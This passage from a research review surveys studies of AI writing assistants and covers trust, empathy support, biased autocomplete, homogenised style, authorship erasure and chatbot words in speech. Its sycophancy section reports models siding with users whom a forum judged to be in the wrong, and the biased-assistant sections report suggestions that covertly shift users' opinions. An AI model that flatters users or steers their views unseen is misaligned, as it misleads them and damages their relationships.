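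AI help made little or no difference to trust, even when the reader knew about it. This was true of both participants' ratings and the money results, so the difference between what people say and what they do doesn't fully explain why other experiments found a disclosure penalty.

A better explanation may be that a message in a trust game is weak evidence of trustworthiness even when a person writes it. Everyone knows that the writer wants money, and a cheat can type a promise to return some of it as easily as an honest person can. AI therefore can't make such a message much less informative. Readers of John's apology, by contrast, had little else from which to judge his warmth.

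Participants with an AI assistant wrote faster, and so gained more trust per minute of writing, whether or not they expected the other player to learn about the AI. If two writers each receive $4, but one writes for four minutes and the other for two, the faster writer earns twice as much per minute even though both are trusted equally. Trust per minute is a more suitable measure for a business email than for a letter of condolence, where the recipient may value the time spent writing.

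### Help for people who comfort strangers

On TalkLife, an online support network, people post about their troubles and other members, most of them untrained, reply. Sharma and colleagues built HAILEY, an assistant that reads a draft reply and suggests changes to make it more empathetic. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) describes a randomised trial with 300 TalkLife members, some of whom wrote with HAILEY's suggestions while the others wrote alone.

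According to Vannoy and colleagues, the AI assistant's suggestions increased the empathy that people expressed in their replies. Those who had found such replies hard to write gained the most, and members showed no sign of coming to rely on the assistant too much. The trial supports the argument that AI can help people who care but struggle to find the words.

For safety reasons, the researchers scored only the empathy in the text and did not ask the people seeking support how the replies made them feel. The trial therefore measured an effect on writing. Whether anyone felt better supported remains unknown, because a reply can contain all the right phrases without comforting its reader.

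For *PeerPen*, researchers built a newer assistant that can either draft a reply or revise one, and interviewed 15 people who had used it to answer real posts. Participants could still feel that a reply was theirs if the intention behind it was their own and they decided what to keep. They also expected that once such tools are common, readers will begin to doubt replies that people wrote without help. The researchers call this problem, which no single writer can solve, authorship spillover.

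*Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan et al., 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from an Indian crisis helpline whose trained counsellors worked without AI. In 1,157 of them, or 1.5%, the person seeking help suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of those who were suspicious, 250 made clear they did not want an AI, and two said they would prefer one.

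People often suspected that a counsellor was an AI when the counsellor didn't answer a question directly (231 cases), gave repetitive (188) or impersonal (161) replies, or took a long time to respond (110). Counsellors who handle several chats at once and follow a safety script will do all of these things. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, by contrast, people were more likely to take a teammate for an AI if the teammate replied quickly.

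Most counsellors responded by assuring the person that they were human. After that, 82% of the people either seemed less suspicious or dropped the subject. When the counsellor instead steered the conversation back to the person's problem, only 48% moved on, and the rest kept asking, became frustrated or left. Counsellors weren't randomly assigned to a response, so some of the difference may be because the people in the second group had more stubborn suspicions. An AI could also give the same assurance.

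The helpline evidence shows that people sometimes suspect AI without a researcher's prompting, at least when they badly need a human and the replies seem mechanical. This qualifies Zhu and Molnar's finding but does not overturn it. The true share is probably higher than 1.5%, because Shah and colleagues could count only suspicions that people expressed. However, the helpline opens many chats with automated messages, and some people may have been asking about those.

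### What a friend might notice

Unlike strangers, Tom knows how Maya usually writes. If she has sent him lower-case texts without punctuation for ten years, three polished paragraphs will look odd to him, even if they would fool every participant in these experiments. He can also ask her about the message the next time they meet. But he may be less inclined to look for signs of AI, since people think that those close to them use it less than Americans in general do. This evidence doesn't show which tendency is stronger.

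Seven minutes is also too short for the effects of an assistant to build up or wear off. A cheerful smart reply may make a stranger seem friendly, but the twentieth "Sounds great!" from a friend could seem dismissive. Pairs paid to discuss rejected work have no shared past that an odd message could call into question, and they don't need to stay on good terms afterwards.

Above all, no participant who praised the sender of a machine-written message later learned about the AI in a real friendship. Zhu and Molnar compared separate groups of readers, who were given different information from the start. If Tom learned after a year that a chatbot had written some of Maya's letters, he might also doubt the ones she wrote herself.

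## Experiments on how the assistant changes what its user says and thinks

Hohenstein and colleagues showed that whoever writes the smart replies can shift the mood of a conversation. An assistant that suggests whole sentences might also change what its user says, and the user might then come to believe what they wrote. Researchers have tested this mainly with opinions on public issues, because they can measure those on a scale and compare people who wrote with and without AI. There is less evidence on private messages, and most of it comes from studies of people who ask AI for advice about a conflict.

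### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3 about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and could accept them word by word with the tab key. They didn't know that the software also instructed the model to explain why social media is good for society or, for about half of them, why it is bad.

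Another 500 people judged which side each sentence took. Among participants who wrote alone, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Using an assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way. Both shifts in opinion were small (d = 0.22 and 0.19), less than half the size of the effect on the text.

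Convenience explains some of the effect on the text, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant more closely. But the assistant also influenced people who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI.

Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. These figures are approximate because the researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant had already affected their answers. People also took the survey in the same sitting, so some may have wanted to seem consistent with what they had written.

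### Biased autocomplete and the failure of warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers addressed some of these weaknesses in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer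 to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who wrote with the AI moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those who wrote without it did not.

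On this scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step, for example from "not sure" towards yes. That is a large change for one short essay, although the researchers had made the assistant strongly one-sided and measured only the short-term effect.

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help, as similar warnings have helped against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion to work. A warning after the essay also comes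 too late to change what someone has written, which matters if people are persuaded by the act of writing.

### Why people may come to believe what they write

Older psychological research found that changing what people write can change what they think. Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations. Suppose Tom missed Maya's party, and Maya isn't sure how much she minds. Her assistant suggests "I was really hurt that you didn't come", and she sends it.

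According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their words and beliefs conflict, so Maya may remove the conflict by deciding that she was hurt. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they do, so Maya would read her own message and conclude that she must have been hurt. The third explanation, biased scanning, is that writing for one side brings that side's reasons to mind. Maya would remember looking for Tom at the party and forget that he had been ill that week.

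The list's weaker effect suggests that people are influenced by what they write as well as by what they read. In an early version of the paper, Williams-Ceci and colleagues concluded that the influence came partly from people writing biased views into their own text. In the published abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they conclude only that easier access to biased information doesn't fully explain the effect. Their caution is sensible because the list and the suggestions also differed in timing. People read the list once before they started, whereas the suggestions kept arriving while they were deciding what to say.

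Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words, which seems to contradict the idea that people are persuaded by what they write. But someone can ignore a suggested sentence and still write about its subject. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found many examples of this when they interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with a biased assistant. Some rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the AI's suggestion still determined their topic.

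The interviews also show how suggestions interrupt thinking. Participants began with their own memories, but when a suggestion appeared, they stopped to read it and decide whether they agreed. They often accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict their views. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could reject or delete any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the AI offered.

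Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, in about 250 seconds instead of 269. They spent at least 37 seconds reading suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. Suggestions on a topic predicted how much people wrote about it, even after the researchers accounted for the suggested text that people had accepted.

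An assistant's suggestion could change what someone thinks about while writing a letter of condolence. If Maya pauses while writing to Tom about his father's death, and the assistant suggests a line about his father being at peace, she may spend the pause deciding whether to use it. Without the suggestion, she might have remembered the afternoon when his father taught her to fish.

### How ordinary assistants change the impression a writer makes

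The researchers in these experiments deliberately biased the AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues instead tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT with ordinary instructions. They measured distortions, meaning systematic differences between how writers come across when they use AI help and when they write in their own words. Their five preregistered studies involved 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers, all in the UK.

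In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between that version and their own.

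Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those, they chose it because it expressed their opinion better. A wish to save effort can't explain this preference, since they had already written their own paragraph. That wish may explain why they edited so little, because they were paid participants with no stake in how strangers saw them.

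More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved. The table shows some of the average differences on 100-point scales. These differences include the effect of the writers' edits and exclude the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph.

| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
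| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

With AI help, writers also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves and found that AI help had made the impressions less accurate.

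The three models changed impressions in similar ways, but the amount of change depended on what the writer supplied. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.2 points when the AI worked from a list of reasons and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. AI also changed impressions of weak writers most. It raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident, and by 2.6 for people who already seemed confident. As a result, writers seemed more alike, and some lost part of their personal style.

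Writers welcomed some of these changes and disliked others. When asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their writing seem clearer, they gave an average rating of 81 out of 100. The average was 35 for making their political views seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did this.

### Attempts to reduce the distortions

Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers accepted the exaggeration because they didn't know about it. They gave 669 new writers the same task, but some had to click through a notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or preferred the AI's version.

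Each notice went to only about 150 to 190 writers, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The notices were also general, so a writer who learns that AI often exaggerates still has to work out whether a particular paragraph does. That is difficult because it is hard to judge how a stranger would read one's own opinion.

The next study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried to reduce the exaggeration by changing the AI's output. The AI worked only from lists of reasons, which had produced the most exaggeration. It made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without any remedy, and 6.2 points more extreme when the researchers added a 113-word instruction to keep the writer's position as it was. That difference could be due to chance.

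The third approach was to have the AI write ten drafts and choose the one closest to how the writer would have sounded. The researchers trained two models on ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place each draft on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The researchers penalized drafts more for being too extreme than for being too moderate, because more writers objected to drafts that were too extreme.

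Suppose the program predicts that readers will place a writer's own paragraph at 70, 20 points above the neutral midpoint. A draft at 78 is 8 points too extreme, and the program multiplies this by 0.688 to get a penalty of 5.5. A draft at 60 is 10 points too moderate, but the multiplier is only 0.448, so its penalty is 4.5. The program would choose the more moderate draft.

This reduced the exaggeration by 55%, to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the remedy. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear too, so drafts that made writers seem less extreme also shrank the gains in perceived confidence and clarity, which writers liked, by more than a quarter each.

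A developer who wants people to like its assistant therefore has some reason to leave the exaggeration in. But the trade-off may not be fixed. The scoring models' predictions were off by an average of 6 and 9 points, about as much as the distortion they were meant to correct, so better predictions might reduce the distortion with less loss of appeal. Writers also chose the more faithful drafts almost half the time.

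### Effects on readers' trust and opinions

The last two studies tested whether distortions change what readers do and think. In a trust game, 802 readers each saw four paragraphs and decided how much of 20 pence to send to each author. They thought the authors would decide how much to return, but the researchers paid everyone a fixed return. The study therefore measured how much readers trusted the authors, not whether the authors deserved it.

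In the other study, almost 8,000 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. Röttger and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot and pairs in which it had changed them a little.

| Advantage of AI-assisted writing | All pairs | Little distortion | Much distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
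| Extra money sent to the author, out of 20p | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Extra change in the reader's opinion, out of 100 | 1.41 | No clear difference | 2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortions themselves increase trust and persuasion. This is plausible because someone who seems informed and confident is easier to believe. But AI changed weak writing most, so the pairs with much distortion probably included many poor human paragraphs. A competent rewrite of a poor paragraph would make its author more trusted and persuasive even if it exaggerated nothing.

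In the earlier trust-game experiments, AI help made little or no difference to messages in which one player asked the other for trust. Someone writing a political paragraph isn't asking for money, so readers may have treated signs of education and confidence as more trustworthy evidence about the writer.

### From political paragraphs to private messages

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that distortions may differ in writing between people who know each other. Senders may check a personal message more carefully than a paid participant checks a paragraph, and recipients have other evidence about the sender. A friend usually already knows whether the sender went to university, for example, but a stranger on a dating app might well infer this from the messages, and AI could mislead them.

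The gain in informativeness probably applies least to private messages. AI can add facts to an argument about immigration, but its only information about Tom's father is what Maya gives it. The shift towards friendliness and optimism is more likely to carry over, because researchers have also found it in smart replies and chatbot conversations. That shift could be welcome in a birthday message, but in a complaint it could hide how angry Maya is, and Tom might not realise that he has something to put right.

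People who type a few notes and ask for a message should expect more distortion than people who ask for a rewrite, but even light editing carries some risk. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise essays from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. The models significantly changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

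Abdulhai and colleagues also found that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. This seems to contradict the finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. The results may differ because Röttger's writers gave the AI a definite opinion, which it could strengthen, while people who leave most of an essay to AI may never give it one. If private messages work the same way, a sender with a clear grievance might sound harsher with AI help, and one who hasn't worked out her feelings might send something bland.

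It is less certain that writing with AI would change someone's feelings about a friend. Self-perception theory applies best to weakly held views, and most people have thought little about fracking. One suggested sentence is unlikely to change Maya's affection for a friend of ten years, but it could much more easily change her view of last night's argument. People often turn to an assistant while they are still making up their minds.

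### Flattery and one-sided advice in personal conflicts

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, its most likely bias is towards that person. Researchers call this sycophancy, AI's tendency to agree with users and approve of their actions even when the users are wrong. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Myra Cheng began studying sycophancy after learning that students were using AI to draft breakup texts.

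Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Stanford University describes one user who had pretended for two years, to a girlfriend, that they were unemployed. The AI called this "unconventional" and said it came from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

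The researchers then tested how flattering answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In this second experiment, those who talked to the flattering version were 25% more convinced they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who talked to the non-flattering version. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 62% and 28%.

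Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants and again found that flattered participants were less willing to take responsibility. According to Stanford University, people also considered flattering and less flattering AI equally objective, perhaps because the AI rarely told users outright that they were right and instead expressed approval in neutral language.

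These experiments tested advice, not drafted messages, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. They suggest a harm that studies of finished messages would miss, because an assistant that persuades Maya she did nothing wrong may prevent the apology altogether. If she still asks for a draft, the assistant will start from her account of the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which would be a serious fault in a message meant to show Tom that Maya understands his point of view.

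In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the gap between the groups could partly reflect the benefit of honest criticism rather than the harm of flattery, because the less flattering AI agreed with the forum that the participant was wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering AI with a neutral version that neither agreed nor disagreed. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

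Longer use of a flattering AI did slightly lower people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, compared with a neutral AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' main three-week study of 1,364 people, participants discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions. Satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 among those with the flattering AI and 5.70 among those with the neutral one. The flattering AI's users spent no less time with other people. The most likely reason for their lower satisfaction is that they came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which made those people seem less special.

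In an experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the flattering AI in a single conversation felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small (d = 0.26 and 0.18), but they suggest that people might have fewer difficult conversations with those involved. When 500 others tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best.

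An assistant can also make a conflict look worse than it was. In *ASIDE* (2026), pairs of people reconstructed one of their own arguments with an AI that suggested what each of them had been thinking. One participant complained that "the tone came out heavier than what we actually said". Another corrected nine of the AI's suggestions about her thoughts. Where the AI had described a grievance, she wrote that she had meant "Hurry up and say you care about me". These people had good reason to correct the AI, because they remembered the argument and their partner would see the result. The political writers had neither reason and mostly left the text unchanged.

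Involving both people also makes it harder for the AI to flatter them, since it can't tell each of them that the other is to blame. Some pairs replaced descriptions of a partner's faults with descriptions of what the partner might have feared. One participant found it easier to see how the other had arrived at each reply.

*SpeakSoftly* (2026) presents an AI tool that encourages couples to use nonviolent communication, a method of expressing feelings and needs without blame, while they argue by text. The reasoning is that people who learn such skills in advance often can't use them when they are upset. A softer message may stop a quarrel from getting worse. But if the tool removes the anger along with the insults, the partner may not learn how serious the complaint is.

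## Measurements of language becoming more alike

Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writers seemed more alike to readers. Other researchers measure whether the language of different people's texts is becoming more alike, which they call homogenisation. People often use this term for three claims without distinguishing them: that AI-assisted texts resemble each other, that individual writers become harder to tell apart, and that people's language changes even when they aren't using AI.

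Each claim can be true without the others. If all of Tom's friends used the same assistant, their messages might sound much the same, but he would still recognise Maya's if she ended each one with "ta-ra". The way they all speak might also stay the same.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted texts resemble each other | A comparison of texts on the same topics, written with and without AI | Texts can look alike because they mention the same things |
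| Writers become harder to tell apart | A test of how often a reader or program names the right author before and after AI rewriting | A topic or signature can give the author away |
| Unaided language changes | Speech or writing that people produced without AI, from before and after chatbots spread | Some of the text may be AI's, or a word may already have been in fashion |

### Indian and American writers

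*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking for time off. Just over half of them got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers hadn't told the model to sound American, but it tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. When an Indian participant typed "S" for the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan, it suggested Scarlett Johansson, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Writing Tools May Erase Cultural Nuances*.

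*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) compared Indian and American texts written with and without AI. The researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts that say similar things in similar words. For each pair of lists a and b, they calculated the cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Indian writing moved towards American writing, with hardly any movement the other way.

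This score combines subject and style, so two people who both accept the suggestion "pizza" score as more alike even if the rest of their sentences differ. In a personal message, a change of subject could matter more than a change of style, because it alters what writers say about themselves. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the AI than the Americans did (53% versus 42%), which may explain part of the one-sided movement.

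Assistants can also shift writing away from an American style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss, each in their own language. They wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. When writing alone, the Japanese used more of these markers than the Americans. With AI, both groups moved towards the style of the draft. The Japanese moved most with the direct draft, and the Americans with the deferential one.

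Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft in a culturally unfamiliar style disrupts people's writing more than one in a familiar style. But the same pattern could arise simply because people who already write deferentially have little room to move towards a deferential draft. The researchers also picked the drafts that contrasted most, so everyday drafts probably change people's writing less. Still, the experiment suggests that the style people's writing converges on depends on whose style the assistant uses.

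Assistants share a style partly because of how they work. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) explains that predicting the next word favours common phrases over rare ones, and that training on human preferences narrows the range further. The review cites research in which AI-written college essays varied less than human ones and mostly resembled those of affluent applicants. Making the model choose its words more randomly isn't enough to restore the lost variety.

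The review also reports that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied. This supports the claim that texts are becoming more alike, but it can't show that people have changed, because chatbots may have written some of those texts.

*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) found no sign that AI use reduces the range of words in scientific texts, and some sign that it increases it. Texts can still become more alike when each uses a wider range of words. For example, if ten friends each pick up "heartfelt" and "cherish" from the same assistant, each friend's vocabulary grows, but their word choices become more similar.

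*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that slightly over a thousand words were affected, out of tens of millions of different words in its collection of papers. That comparison probably understates the change, because those tens of millions must be mostly names, symbols and misspellings that few readers ever see.

### Whether a rewritten message still identifies its author

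Sourati and colleagues warn that homogenisation removes clues to who wrote a text. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured this loss with authorship attribution, in which software matches a text to one of several known writers.

Researchers tested whether two programs could identify which of 50 bloggers wrote a post, after giving the programs many earlier posts by each blogger. The simpler program counts short sequences of letters and words, and works out which combinations best separate the writers. The other, LUAR, is a neural network that turns each post into a list of numbers and averages each writer's lists into a profile. It then matches a new post to the writer with the nearest profile. Both programs named the right blogger about 81% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

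LUAR relies heavily on style. When the researchers shuffled the words in the texts, its accuracy fell from 71% to about 21%, while a program that relies mainly on subject matter lost almost no accuracy.

The researchers then had a small language model rewrite the new posts "for clarity and professionalism" and ran the programs again. They did the same with work emails and news articles, all written before modern chatbots. The table shows how often LUAR named the right author.

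| Texts | Number of writers | By guessing | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

Malik and Awan call the drop in accuracy the idiolect erasure rate, an idiolect being one person's way of using language. For blogs it is 81.5 − 15.0 = 66.5 percentage points. The simpler program's accuracy fell by 38.5 points on the same posts. Larger commercial models caused similar drops. LUAR's accuracy fell by 58.5 points after GPT-4o-mini rewrote the blogs and by 60.5 after Gemini did.

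Analyzing more rewritten messages helped little. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified all of them from eight original posts each, but only about half from rewritten posts, however many were used. Telling the assistant to preserve the writer's voice helped the simpler program, but rewriting still removed most of the information LUAR needed to identify writers.

LUAR's accuracy on news articles barely changed after rewriting because each journalist covered one subject, so it could still link a rewritten story about oil to the reporter who covers oil. Tom can also recognize Maya's messages by their content, because rewriting removes more of her style than of what she knows. If a message mentions the night the car broke down outside Leeds, he knows that she is behind it, however it is worded.

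Tom might still succeed where the software failed. Malik and Awan trained the programs only on original writing, whereas Tom might receive Maya's rewritten messages for a year and learn how she sounds with an assistant. To find out whether rewriting erases a person's style or only changes it, the researchers would also have to train the programs on rewritten texts. They did find that the rewritten texts had become harder to tell apart, which suggests that at least some of the loss is real.

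Tom's task is also different because his phone shows him Maya's name. He only has to notice whether a message sounds like her, not pick her out of 50 people.

Some people will want to be harder to recognise. For example, someone complaining anonymously about an employer may be safer if software can't match the complaint to their emails.

### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of whether people's own language has changed, because a chatbot may have supplied the written words. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. They counted uses of 20 words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "surpass". For comparison, they counted uses of 87 synonyms, such as "explore", which should also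 have become more common if podcasters had simply begun to discuss different topics.

The chatbot words became about 23% more common on average. The synonyms became about 3% more common, which could be due to chance. The results for individual words are less consistent. "Surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial", which chatbots also favour, became significantly rarer. "Align" may have risen because people now talk about aligning AI with human values.

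The sample is also small for words this rare. "Delve" went from roughly 30 uses to 50, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers matched the number of episodes from each podcast but not their length, and the share of words from Lex Fridman's podcast rose from about a fifth to nearly a third. Some of the change may therefore reflect how he and his guests talk.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used far more data in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classified as unscripted conversation. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, the researchers used a synthetic control. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and weighted them so that their combined use matched that of "delve"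 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used this combination to predict how common "delve" would have been afterwards.

The researchers found that 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" occurred in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the blend predicted. The excess was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result could be due to chance. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

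The researchers used two further checks to rule out ordinary language change. They repeated the analysis with 28 invented release dates from before ChatGPT and found no rise. They also examined 3,535 words and found that use had increased for 28 of the 36 most typical of ChatGPT, so the rise was not limited to "delve".

The timing links the change to ChatGPT but doesn't show how the words reached the speakers. Speakers may have picked them up from a chatbot, from AI-written articles or from colleagues. Some hosts may also have had a chatbot draft their questions. The program that looked for scripted speech could have missed this, because it was right only about 90% of the time and judged whole episodes.

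"Delve" then became less common. By early 2026, science and technology podcasters used it about 15% less than the blend predicted. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI, and newer OpenAI models also use it less. A less conspicuous phrase might last longer, because people can only avoid what they notice.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot changes someone's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

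The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot caused this difference. But people copy each other's words to a similar degree, and participants already knew both synonyms. The test also came minutes later, in much the same game, so it doesn't show that anyone still preferred "mug" the next day.

Studies of wider changes in writing report weaker effects or none. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a smaller change in news writing than others had reported for scientific English. Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew article *בני אדם לא מתחילים לכתוב כמו ChatGPT* describes a project by two Harvard students who compared ten years of people's online writing with ChatGPT's answers and found no sign that the two were converging. Both findings are compatible with the podcast results, because a few dozen words can spread without changing how people write in general. There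 is good evidence that the use of some words has changed in unaided public talk, but none so far of a change in unaided conversations between friends.

### How people and chatbots adapt to each other

People who talk to each other borrow each other's words, mostly without noticing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined whether people also do this with ChatGPT, using real conversations in eight languages. For each type of word, Blevins calculated how much more likely a reply was to contain it when the previous message did:

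P(reply contains it | previous message contains it) − P(reply contains it)

If Tom uses words like "not" in 40% of all his replies, but in 48% of his replies to messages that contain such words, his score is 0.08.

| Who is adapting, in English | Function words, such as "the" and "with" | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to other people | 0.020–0.036 | 0.103–0.132 |
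| ChatGPT to people | 0.068 | 0.442 |

People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they do to each other, while ChatGPT adapted to them two to three times as much. ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in all eight languages. However, the comparison with human conversations covers only English, and the ChatGPT models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the gap for nouns is unsurprising, since a chatbot answering a question about a recipe usually has to repeat the ingredients.

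Even if people adapt to a chatbot at an ordinary rate, the effect on the population could be unusual. When they all adapt to the same chatbot, their language becomes more alike, instead of habits spreading in many directions as they do when friends adapt to each other.

ChatGPT tends to mirror its users' wording in conversation, but it can still replace a user's style when asked to make a message more professional. The mirroring therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Malik and Awan's results.

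### Why a useful assistant can reduce variety

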